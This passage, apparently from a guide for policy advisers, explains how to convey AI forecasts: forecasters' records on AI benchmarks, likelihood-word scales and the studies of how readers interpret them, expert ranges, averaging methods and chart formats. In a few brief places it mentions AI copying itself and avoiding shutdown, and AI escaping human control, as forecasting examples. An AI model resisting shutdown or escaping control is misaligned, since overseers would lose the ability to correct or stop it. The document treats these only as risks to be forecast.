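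Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Most forecasters, however, correctly predicted no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

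Todd chose the questions and graded his own forecasts, although he graded them harshly. More importantly, the misses aren't independent, because progress stayed on a faster trend than many people expected, so cautious forecasts were wrong on several measures at once. Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same group's forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

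The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 2022 tournament, which tested forecasts over a longer period. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
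|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people expected far too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple assumption that current trends would continue.

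### Whether good AI forecasters know more about extinction

Superforecasters gave low probabilities both to fast AI progress and to extinction, and they were wrong about progress. The tournament data doesn't support siding with the experts on extinction for that reason. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. This was a weak test, because most of the questions weren't about AI and the participants differed little in accuracy. Nobody has shown that skill at forecasting AI carries over to forecasting extinction, though it may.

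The 2023 project suggests why it might not carry over. Its 22 participants spent eight weeks on their disagreement, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Both sides thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group). Yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and when AI would far surpass humans. A mathematics score is little evidence on most of these questions. The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

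The speed of AI progress still matters somewhat to estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Someone who has been surprised by how fast AI has progressed should therefore probably raise their own estimate, perhaps to several times what it was, but that is different from adopting the extinction estimate of whoever best predicted benchmark results.

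AI forecasters don't solve the problem yet. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how their performance declines on more unusual ones.

### When to give a number, and what to give instead

When a forecast says AI will reach a capability by a certain date, an adviser should give the probability, the exact test and the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, though they warn about how the milestones are defined. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The adviser should tell a minister that the 96% is the chance of AI passing these exams. The adviser can add that recent forecasts have mostly predicted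 slower progress than occurred, but should not invent a correction to the probability.

Near-term harms also warrant a probability, as long as it comes with a threshold and a date, because they partly resemble past accidents and crimes and people will find out fairly soon whether the forecasts were right. The 2026 panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups put the chance of it happening by 2035 at 50%, assuming it happens at all. If "at all" means by 2050, the experts' overall probability for 2035 is roughly 0.62 × 50%, or 31%.

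An adviser shouldn't lead with a single probability for a one-off catastrophe such as extinction. Decision-makers will still ask how likely it is, and "we can't say" is a bad answer. It would be better to tell them that many expert estimates lie between a fraction of 1% and somewhat over 10%, that nobody has a tested way to choose among them, and that faster AI progress would probably raise the risk. The adviser can then describe a few scenarios and what the government would need to do in each.

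A bound on the probability is often enough to make the decision. If a measure is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1%, the minister need not choose between 0.38% and 3%. If it makes sense only above 5%, the decision depends on the disputed number, and the adviser should tell the minister so. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. It would be sensible to check that those policies are also adequate if the risk is high.

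The adviser should also list signs to watch for. In the 2023 project, both sides cared whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and its absence by 2030 would reassure the other side. The RAND review suggests reassessing longer timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The review also warns against treating such signs as automatic triggers for action, because AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. A government can still commit in advance to a prompt review if one appears, and name an official responsible for starting it.

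## Choosing between likelihood words and numbers

An adviser passing on a probability can write it as a word, such as "likely", or as a number. Most organizations prefer words, but readers can badly misunderstand them. In March 1951, a joint assessment by American intelligence officials concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the assessment, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds.

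Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. He recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This was the office's twenty-ninth assessment, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the problem. They started with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and the scale ran down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned putting adjectives such as "serious"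 or "distinct" in front of it.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language false precision, and he gave up hope of printing the chart in every assessment. David Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

Kent's rule about "possible" would improve a lot of writing on AI. The claim "AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon" means only that the writer doesn't think it is impossible. Writers should give the odds if they can estimate them, and otherwise say that they can't.

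### The same words on different scales

Several institutions now have a chart like Kent's. The table shows the scales from ODNI's rules for American intelligence agencies, the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

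| US intelligence | UK intelligence | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
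| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A probability of 42% is "unlikely" on the US intelligence scale, a "realistic possibility" on the UK one and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. A probability of 60% is "likely" on both intelligence scales but not on the climate panel's. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%.

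The climate panel's ranges overlap on purpose. Its "likely" runs to 100%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", but most people who see the two phrases side by side will assume that "likely" stops at 90%. The UK ranges have gaps between them, and one gap contains 50%, so no UK phrase covers the invented forecaster's 50% chance that AI does X by the end of 2030. The US scale leaves out everything below 1%, including the superforecasters' 0.38% for human extinction from AI.

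The climate panel prefers that authors with enough information give the full distribution or a range such as 90–95% instead of likelihood words. It also forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", for which it has separate ratings of evidence and agreement.

### What readers make of the words

Readers without a chart defining likelihood words tend to interpret strong ones as closer to 50% than intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", which officially means at least 90%, to mean less than 70%. Those who could open the official chart at any time did only a little better than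 those who had no chart. When the researchers printed the range next to the word, the share of best guesses outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

To test "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers negated several statements, which made some sentences confusing. Volunteers had to work out, for example, what it meant for heat waves to be very unlikely not to become more frequent. That can't explain the results for "very likely", which held up when Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the work in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Fordham University's summary, that study sampled more than 11,000 people in 24 countries, and the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. People also misread low probabilities. According to Mother Jones' *It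 Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, when the IPCC means less than 10%. An official who made the same mistake with an AI forecast would treat a less than 10% risk of disaster as a risk of about 40%.

The US scale has no overlapping ranges, so it should be easier to follow. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested it in *Verbal probabilities* (2019) on 924 people, just over half of them Australian. Everyone read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability each was meant to convey. A quarter saw only the words. The rest could also click a link to the chart, hover over the phrase to see its range, or read the range in brackets in the sentence.

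| What readers saw | Overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the chart | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link helped so little partly because many people never used it. Only 47% of those who had it ever clicked, and they did so for about two of the eight statements on average. Even among the people who clicked, the overlap was only 44%, compared with 66% for ranges in brackets. A chart inside the back cover of an AI report, which is roughly what Kent wanted, will probably work no better for a busy minister.

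The overlap figures understate how well readers' interpretations matched the official ranges. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a reader's range and the official range by the full span the two covered together. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–70% would therefore score only 40% against the official 55–80%, even though their range falls entirely inside it. The second column avoids this problem and shows the same ranking.

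Wintle and colleagues also asked people what the US phrases meant to them outside any report. The answers matched the official scale fairly well, but people took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the official one and "almost certainly" to mean a lower one. This is a problem for forecasts of AI catastrophes because many of the published estimates are at the low end of the scale.

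### Whether to keep the word beside the number

If the number is enough to tell readers how likely an event is, the word may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this on 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Each participant saw the NATO scale and then read an intelligence forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. One group's forecast used "likely" or "unlikely", another's used a range such as 60–90%, and a third's used both.

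Among readers who had seen the full scale, an average of 40% of each reader's range fell inside NATO's when the forecast used words alone. The average was 72% with words and numbers together and 75% with numbers alone, and the difference between those two was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers' best guesses fell inside NATO's range 40% of the time with words alone and 69% of the time with either of the other formats. Readers given only words also assigned "likely" and "unlikely" almost the same median probability, close to 50%, even though they had read the scale moments earlier.

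That last result is probably exaggerated. The sentence said that *half* of the civilians would survive or die, and readers who saw no other number may have relied on that one. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, where the statements came from real reports, people given only words had no trouble telling "likely" from "unlikely". Both experiments also partly test copying, since it is easier to answer 60–90% when the page says 60–90%. But readers who can repeat the forecaster's number have at least received it, which many of those given only words had not.

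Mandel and Irwin conclude that organizations should drop likelihood words. They point to a study of information for cancer patients, in which people overestimated the likelihood of side effects far more when "common" appeared beside the figure than when the figure appeared alone. They also warn that readers can mistake "likely (55–80%)" for a forecaster's statement that the chance is somewhere between 55% and 80%. The range in brackets only defines the word, and the forecaster may have had exactly 60% in mind.

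Budescu and colleagues prefer to keep both the word and the range, but fit the range to each statement. One finding could be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)", with the narrower range signalling firmer knowledge. When the printed ranges were narrower, their volunteers also gave narrower ranges. This solves the problem Mandel and Irwin describe, because the brackets then hold the forecaster's own range. An adviser whose department requires a word can do the same with a single figure and write "likely (about 60%)". Where no rule requires the word, there is little reason to include it.

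### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes. Psychologists call this directionality. "There is a small chance that AI will escape human control by 2030" makes people think of ways it could happen, while "it is unlikely that AI will escape human control by 2030" makes them think of reasons it won't. A listener might interpret either sentence as a 10% chance but want precautions only after hearing the first.

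In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same numerical probability. So an adviser who expresses a probability accurately in words can still imply a recommendation, perhaps without noticing.

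The official scales have this problem too. An American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The British phrase makes preparing sound worthwhile, and the American one doesn't. Within the UK scale, a forecast that rises from 35% to 40% changes from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility", so readers could mistake a five-point revision for a change of mind.

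Readers also disagree more about what negative phrases mean. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, readers' best guesses for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The climate panel's guidance also cites evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. This is a particular worry when the outcome is human extinction.

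Numbers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both. For AI, that would mean writing "a 10% chance that AI escapes human control by 2030, and a 90% chance that it doesn't". This is a little clumsy, but it fits in one sentence and makes the adviser's choice of framing less likely to sway the decision-maker.

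### How much accuracy rounding loses

Even if everyone understood the words perfectly, a seven-step scale would lose information. In 2018, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured the effect of this loss using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They replaced each percentage with a single value representing the matching phrase, then scored the forecasts again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, even with the phrases US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The loss of accuracy didn't depend on extreme probabilities or on questions about the very near future.

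Replacing a numerical forecast with a likelihood word loses accuracy when readers take the word to mean a different number. A well-calibrated forecaster who says *p* can expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. Replacing *p* with another number *r* worsens the expected score by (*p* − *r*)². For example, a forecast of 78% is "likely" on the US scale, and a reader who assumes the middle of that range will use 67.5%. This raises the expected score from 0.172 to 0.183, which is about 6% worse. For a forecast of 68%, the loss would be almost nothing.

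The Brier score understates the harm of replacing numbers with words when forecasting rare disasters. On the UK scale, the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% are both a "remote chance", so a reader given only the words would miss an eightfold disagreement. Treating 0.38% as 2.5%, the middle of the "remote chance" range, would worsen the expected Brier score by less than 0.0005. But a government might reasonably accept a precaution at 2.5% that it would reject at 0.38%. The monitoring scheme in the earlier example paid for itself if the chance of an accident was above 4%. An official who heard only that an accident was a "remote chance" couldn't tell whether the scheme was worthwhile.

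Fine distinctions between probabilities are worth keeping only if the forecaster can make them. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers could do so on geopolitical questions that were resolved soon enough to score. Nobody has shown that anyone can tell a 3% chance of human extinction from AI from a 5% chance, so the case for precision is much weaker for that question. It is better to give a range that reflects the forecaster's uncertainty, such as "between 0.3% and 5%", which is still more informative than "remote".

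### Reasons for preferring words

Mandel and Irwin cite several studies finding that people who write forecasts generally prefer words and people who read them generally prefer numbers. Writers have some decent reasons, including that words are easier to use. In The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, a practitioner complained that the US scale is "restrictive and cumbersome" because the best analysis often goes out in a quick email or phone call. The practitioner has sat through debates about whether something was likely or very likely, and thinks the customer only needed to know it was "likely, and more than probable". But "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing on the US scale. If someone who works with the scale can rank them differently, a minister could too.

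"About 70%" takes no longer to say than "likely". Choosing the number takes effort, but so does choosing between "likely" and "very likely", as debates over those words show. Ease does matter for people without practice. The War College officials' estimates were less accurate as percentages than as phrases, so an adviser who wants an official's own view might ask for a phrase first. Experienced forecasters have had that practice, so this result doesn't justify their withholding a number.

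In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people with weaker numeracy had more trouble matching the official scale of likelihood words. Some organizations worry that many readers can't handle numbers, but using the scale instead does little to help those readers.

The UK government uses likelihood words instead of figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure could make them seem more precise than they are. That danger is real, but numerical phrases such as "about 55%" and "somewhere between 40% and 70%" also signal imprecision, and they show how much there is. When a forecast uses only a word, readers differ in how much imprecision they assume.

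Experience in Canada suggests that analysts can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which Alan Barnes had his intelligence unit put a score out of ten after each likelihood phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff at first resisted the numbers, especially percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. Barnes reports that they came to accept the numbers, and that using them made staff consider their judgements more carefully. He was reporting on his own project, so his favourable account calls for some caution. A history published by the CIA describes an earlier experiment, in January 1976, in which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its major product lines.

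Words also help a group of authors agree on a text. Budescu and colleagues accept that a vague term can bridge disagreements among climate scientists, and a committee of AI experts might agree on "likely" when it could not settle on 60% or 75%. Sometimes the only alternative to a vague sentence is no sentence at all. But the members of Kent's board agreed on "serious possibility" when their estimates ran from 20% to 80%, and the wording hid that gap from the policy planners, who needed to know about it. Authors who can't agree on a number can each write one down and publish the spread.

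Mandel and Irwin also mention a less respectable reason for using words, which is that they are harder to prove wrong. A forecaster who said in 2022 that AI was "unlikely" to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 could defend that today more easily than one who said 2.3%.

### Rewriting an AI forecast

Suppose the sentence "Experts think AGI is likely this decade" summarizes an invented survey of 20 AI researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities, though definitions vary. The researchers' median probability was 60% that AI will match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2030, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development.

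On the US and UK scales, the writer could keep "likely". On the climate panel's scale, the writer would have to say "AGI is about as likely as not this decade" or use "more likely than not", an extra term the panel allows in some circumstances. An official who had moved from climate policy to AI policy might therefore read the original sentence as meaning a probability of at least 66%.

"This decade" causes a similar problem, because some people end the decade in 2029 and others in 2030. If the same researchers gave 48% for the end of 2029, the likelihood phrase would drop to "roughly even chance" on the US scale and "realistic possibility" on the UK one. For AGI, defining the event precisely matters more than the choice of scale. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define events as precisely as possible before attaching any probability, since readers who disagree about a forecast may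 be interpreting the event differently.

A better version would read:

> The median answer among 20 AI researchers was a 60% chance ("likely" on the US scale) that AI will match top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by 31 December 2030. They assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development. We have low confidence in this estimate because it is based on the researchers' judgement, there are few past cases to compare, and the answers ranged from 20% to 90%. Tests of AI on month-long research projects, due next spring, could change the estimate substantially.

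The second paragraph states analytic confidence separately from the probability, as the American rules require. It also follows the British practice of briefly explaining each confidence rating. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or volatile the subject is. They then explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, if appropriate, what would reduce it. A minister who read only "low confidence" could discard the 60%, but the explanation gives the minister a reason to wait until spring if the decision allows.

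An adviser who has only the original sentence shouldn't convert "likely" into a figure such as 60%, because the experts may have been using one of these scales or none. It is better to ask them for a number or, if they won't give one, to quote the word and tell the minister that the intended probability is unknown.

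## Showing a range without hiding its shape

A precise number can leave out most of a forecast, especially a forecast of when something will happen. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These dates divide the future into four equally likely periods of very different lengths.

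| First restriction of a release | Chance | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2028 | 25% | about 10% |
| 2029–2030 | 25% | about 12% |
| 2031–2034 | 25% | about 6% |
| After 2034, or never | 25% | not stated |

A minister who hears only "2030" will probably expect the first restriction that year. But the chance that it comes in 2030 is only about 12%, and there is a 25% chance that it comes by the end of 2028, when the minister may have prepared nothing.

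"2028 to 2034" is better, but many people would take those years as the earliest and latest possible dates. The experts saw an even chance that the first restriction would fall outside them. The range also doesn't show that 2029 and 2030 together are as likely as 2031 to 2034 combined.

"50%" is the worst of the three because it has no deadline, and the same experts gave the same event 25% and 75% for other dates. Someone who hears "fifty-fifty" may also think the experts have no idea.

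With all three dates, a reader can work out how a year without a restriction would change the forecast. If 2028 ends without one and nobody has learned anything else, the chance of a restriction by the end of 2030 is 25/75, or 33%, and the median date moves to about 2032, even though no expert has changed their mind.

The dates are useful only if the reader knows exactly what event they refer to. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as the forecast event because Anthropic had already released the models. A minister who had heard "a 50% chance that a government restricts an AI model by 2030" would reasonably have thought that the forecast had come true within the week.

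Giving the main reasons on each side also helps. Experts who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier model and to EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late one thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate a product's use after its release.

Sometimes a whole set of dates depends on a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% lowers the three probabilities to 20%, 40% and 60%, and moves the date for an even chance from 2050 to around 2057. These figures are approximate because multiplying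 two medians doesn't give an exact median. The heading above the result gives 2050 without the condition.

### One expert's range and the spread between experts

The dates for a government restriction show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports both for an earlier question to the same panel, about the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030. The median answer was 20%, and three different ranges could be reported with it.

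| What the range describes | Middle half |
|---|---|
| A typical expert's own uncertainty | 8% to 35% |
| The spread of experts' central estimates | 10% to 40% |
| Both combined | 7% to 46% |

Each expert gave a low, a central and a high figure, with a 25% chance that the truth would be below the low figure and a 25% chance that it would be above the high one. The first row runs from the median low figure to the median high figure. The second row uses only the central figures and shows the range of their middle half. The third row is based on a full distribution that the researchers estimated for the panel, which includes each expert's uncertainty and the differences between experts.

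A briefing could follow "experts expect 20%" with any of these ranges, and few readers would ask which one it was. A transport department planning for 2030 needs the combined range, because it has to cope with whatever happens. Someone deciding whether to consult a second expert should look at the spread between experts.

If every expert counts equally, the variance of the combined distribution is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose two experts expect 20% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each expert's variance is 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the midpoint, which adds another 100. Half of the combined variance of 200 therefore comes from disagreement, and the combined standard deviation is √200, or about 14 points.

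In the real panel, across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. A briefing that shows only one kind of range therefore leaves out about half of the variation. Among members of the public, only 37% came from individuals' own uncertainty.

The panel's charts are easy to misread for the same reason. Their shaded bands widen over time like an ordinary forecast's margin of error, but they show only the spread of the experts' central estimates. Murphy and colleagues warn in the captions that these are not confidence intervals. An official who pastes the chart into a slide without its caption will lose the warning.

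For yes-or-no events, the spread between experts can be the most useful thing to report. The panel's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. But a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Readers who saw only the median could not have known how widely the experts disagreed.

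### When an average describes nobody

Suppose half of a panel gives an AI disaster a 1% chance and the other half gives it 40%. The ordinary mean is 20.5%. Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds, which works like this:

- A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and a 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667.
- Multiplying the two gives 0.00673, and the square root of that is 0.082.
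- Converting back to a probability gives 0.082 / 1.082, or about 7.6%.

Nobody on the panel believes 20.5% or 7.6%. "Between 1% and 40%" isn't much better, because it suggests that opinions are spread across the range when they are at its two ends.

How the estimates are combined makes little difference when they are moderate. For the 40% and 80% estimates that bin Laden was in the compound, averaging the probabilities gives 60% and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 62%. The difference is large for AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the worried group's estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Averaging these gives about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

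Forecasters disagree about whether the mean or the geometric mean is better. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean. The mean is the natural choice for a minister who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, as in the bin Laden case, but it barely responds to how low the low estimates are. If the lower half of the panel's estimates were 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would fall only to about 20%, while the geometric mean would fall to 2.5%. The geometric mean has also scored slightly better on large sets of ordinary forecasting questions, but that is weak evidence about how it would perform on a one-off disaster.

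If a cost-benefit calculation needs a single number, the ordinary mean seems the better default, because expected losses depend directly on the probability. The adviser should still describe the two camps first. If a precaution is worth buying only when the risk is above 10%, a minister using the mean would buy it and one using the geometric mean would not, yet neither half of the panel thinks the decision is close. Finding out why the two camps disagree would help the minister more than choosing a formula.

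*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI would progress. A finance ministry that knows this won't expect better forecasts of AI capabilities to settle the disagreement.

### Whether decision-makers can use a wide range

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) makes the best-known case against giving officials a single number. Its main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed American laws would change the federal deficit. In 2010 the office and a congressional tax committee estimated that the Obamacare health reforms would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 they estimated that a bill to undo part of those reforms would save $337 billion. The 2017 estimate came with a warning that the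 responses of employers, insurers and patients were hard to predict, but it gave no range, so a member of Congress couldn't tell whether a saving of $100 billion, or no saving at all, was also plausible.

Manski calls this "conventional certitude", meaning that people generally accept a number as true although it may not be. He thinks it leads to bad policy because officials who don't know how uncertain a prediction is see little reason to hedge, or to pay for research that might improve it. He suggests that the budget office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of its distribution. If Congress must have one number, the office can still supply one from within that range.

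Practitioners often reply that wide ranges are useless to decision-makers. An econometrician told Manski in 1988 that clients need a point estimate and can't be given a bound. In 2010 a former CBO director told him that Congress would be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a study of the debate over minimum alcohol prices in Britain, one academic didn't expect ministers to promise "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35" but would have settled for some acknowledgement that the figure came from a model.

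Manski accepts that a single number simplifies decisions but points out that it can also make them worse. He finds little evidence for the broader claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty, since people vary widely in how they handle it. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has heard the same objection from its scientists' audiences. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* replies that many decision-makers do want to know about uncertainty, and that they need to know about it to decide rationally. For officials who insist on a plain "safe" or "not safe", it recommends first defining how certain "safe" has to be, so that scientists can then give an unqualified answer. A minister could similarly ask to be told when the chance of a dangerous AI capability within two years passes 20%.

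A range has little value until someone connects it to a decision. Toby Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of AI that transforms the world runs from 3 to 100 years from now, which is hard to act on by itself. But he also gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives in the next five years, and an official whose safety programme would take five years to set up can use that figure when deciding whether to start now.

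Narrowing the interval to make it look more useful would be a mistake, because the official would then prepare for too few outcomes. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* acknowledges that most policymakers prefer single numbers with small ranges, but it offers a better remedy. Scientists can identify which uncertainties affect the decision and look for options that work across that range of uncertainty, instead of making an unhelpful list of every possible doubt.

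An unexplained range can also do harm. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, cites earlier evidence that ranges make people more worried and reduce their understanding. The researchers therefore put an explanation of the uncertainty next to the range. For an AI forecast, one sentence of explanation is often enough, such as "the range is wide because experts disagree about whether companies will voluntarily hold back dangerous models".

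### Formats for a reader with one minute

An interval is the quickest format to read and the easiest to say aloud. It should always come with its probability, because "2028 to 2034" means something different as a 50% interval than as an 80% one. Adding the median helps, but the reader still learns nothing about the outcomes outside the interval, which account for half of the probability in the restriction forecast.

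A fan chart shows a central line surrounded by bands that usually widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. The Bank of England uses one for economic growth. This format suits a quantity that changes over time, such as the driverless share of ride-hailing trips. The panel's combined distribution for that question has a middle half of about 3% to 20% in 2027 and 7% to 46% in 2030, so the bands would spread out quickly. A fan chart is a poor fit for the date of a single event, and a reader with one minute may spend half of it working out what the bands mean. (It does keep the forecaster's range on record, which matters if the central line later turns out to be wrong.)

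A dot plot shows probability as dots that people can count, instead of as areas. With 20 dots, each worth 5%, the restriction forecast would have five dots before the end of 2028, five in 2029–2030, five in 2031–2034 and five in a box marked "later or never". Readers can see the shape from the crowding of dots in the early years, without needing any statistics. However, placing dots within each period means guessing at detail that the forecast's three dates don't provide. The plot also needs a label explaining what a dot stands for, since another kind of dot plot uses one dot for each expert. That kind is the best way to show a panel split between 1% and 40%, because the two clusters are obvious.

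A short table takes slightly longer to read than an interval, but it can go into an email or be read out over the phone. The adviser can choose rows that match the reader's deadlines, such as the next election or the end of a budget period, and can include a row for "never", which intervals and fan charts tend to leave out. For most AI timelines, a table of three or four rows is probably the best choice for a busy reader, with a dot plot beside it if there is room.

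Conversation allows for less detail than a table. In the online discussion of Ord's essay, one reader asked how to describe broad timelines to friends who don't think in distributions. The reader had told people that transformative AI could well happen between 2030 and 2040, but they found this vague and unhelpful. Ord said he didn't know the best answer, but suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" transformative AI before 2030 and consider it likely to arrive by 2040.

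Another participant proposed giving the 25%, 50% and 75% points. American universities publish a similar range for admitted students' test scores, and teenagers and their parents seem to understand it. The first reader expected three numbers to confuse more than nine people in ten. Nobody in the discussion had tested either version. The participants also argued about whether AI 2027 should have had a later year in its title.

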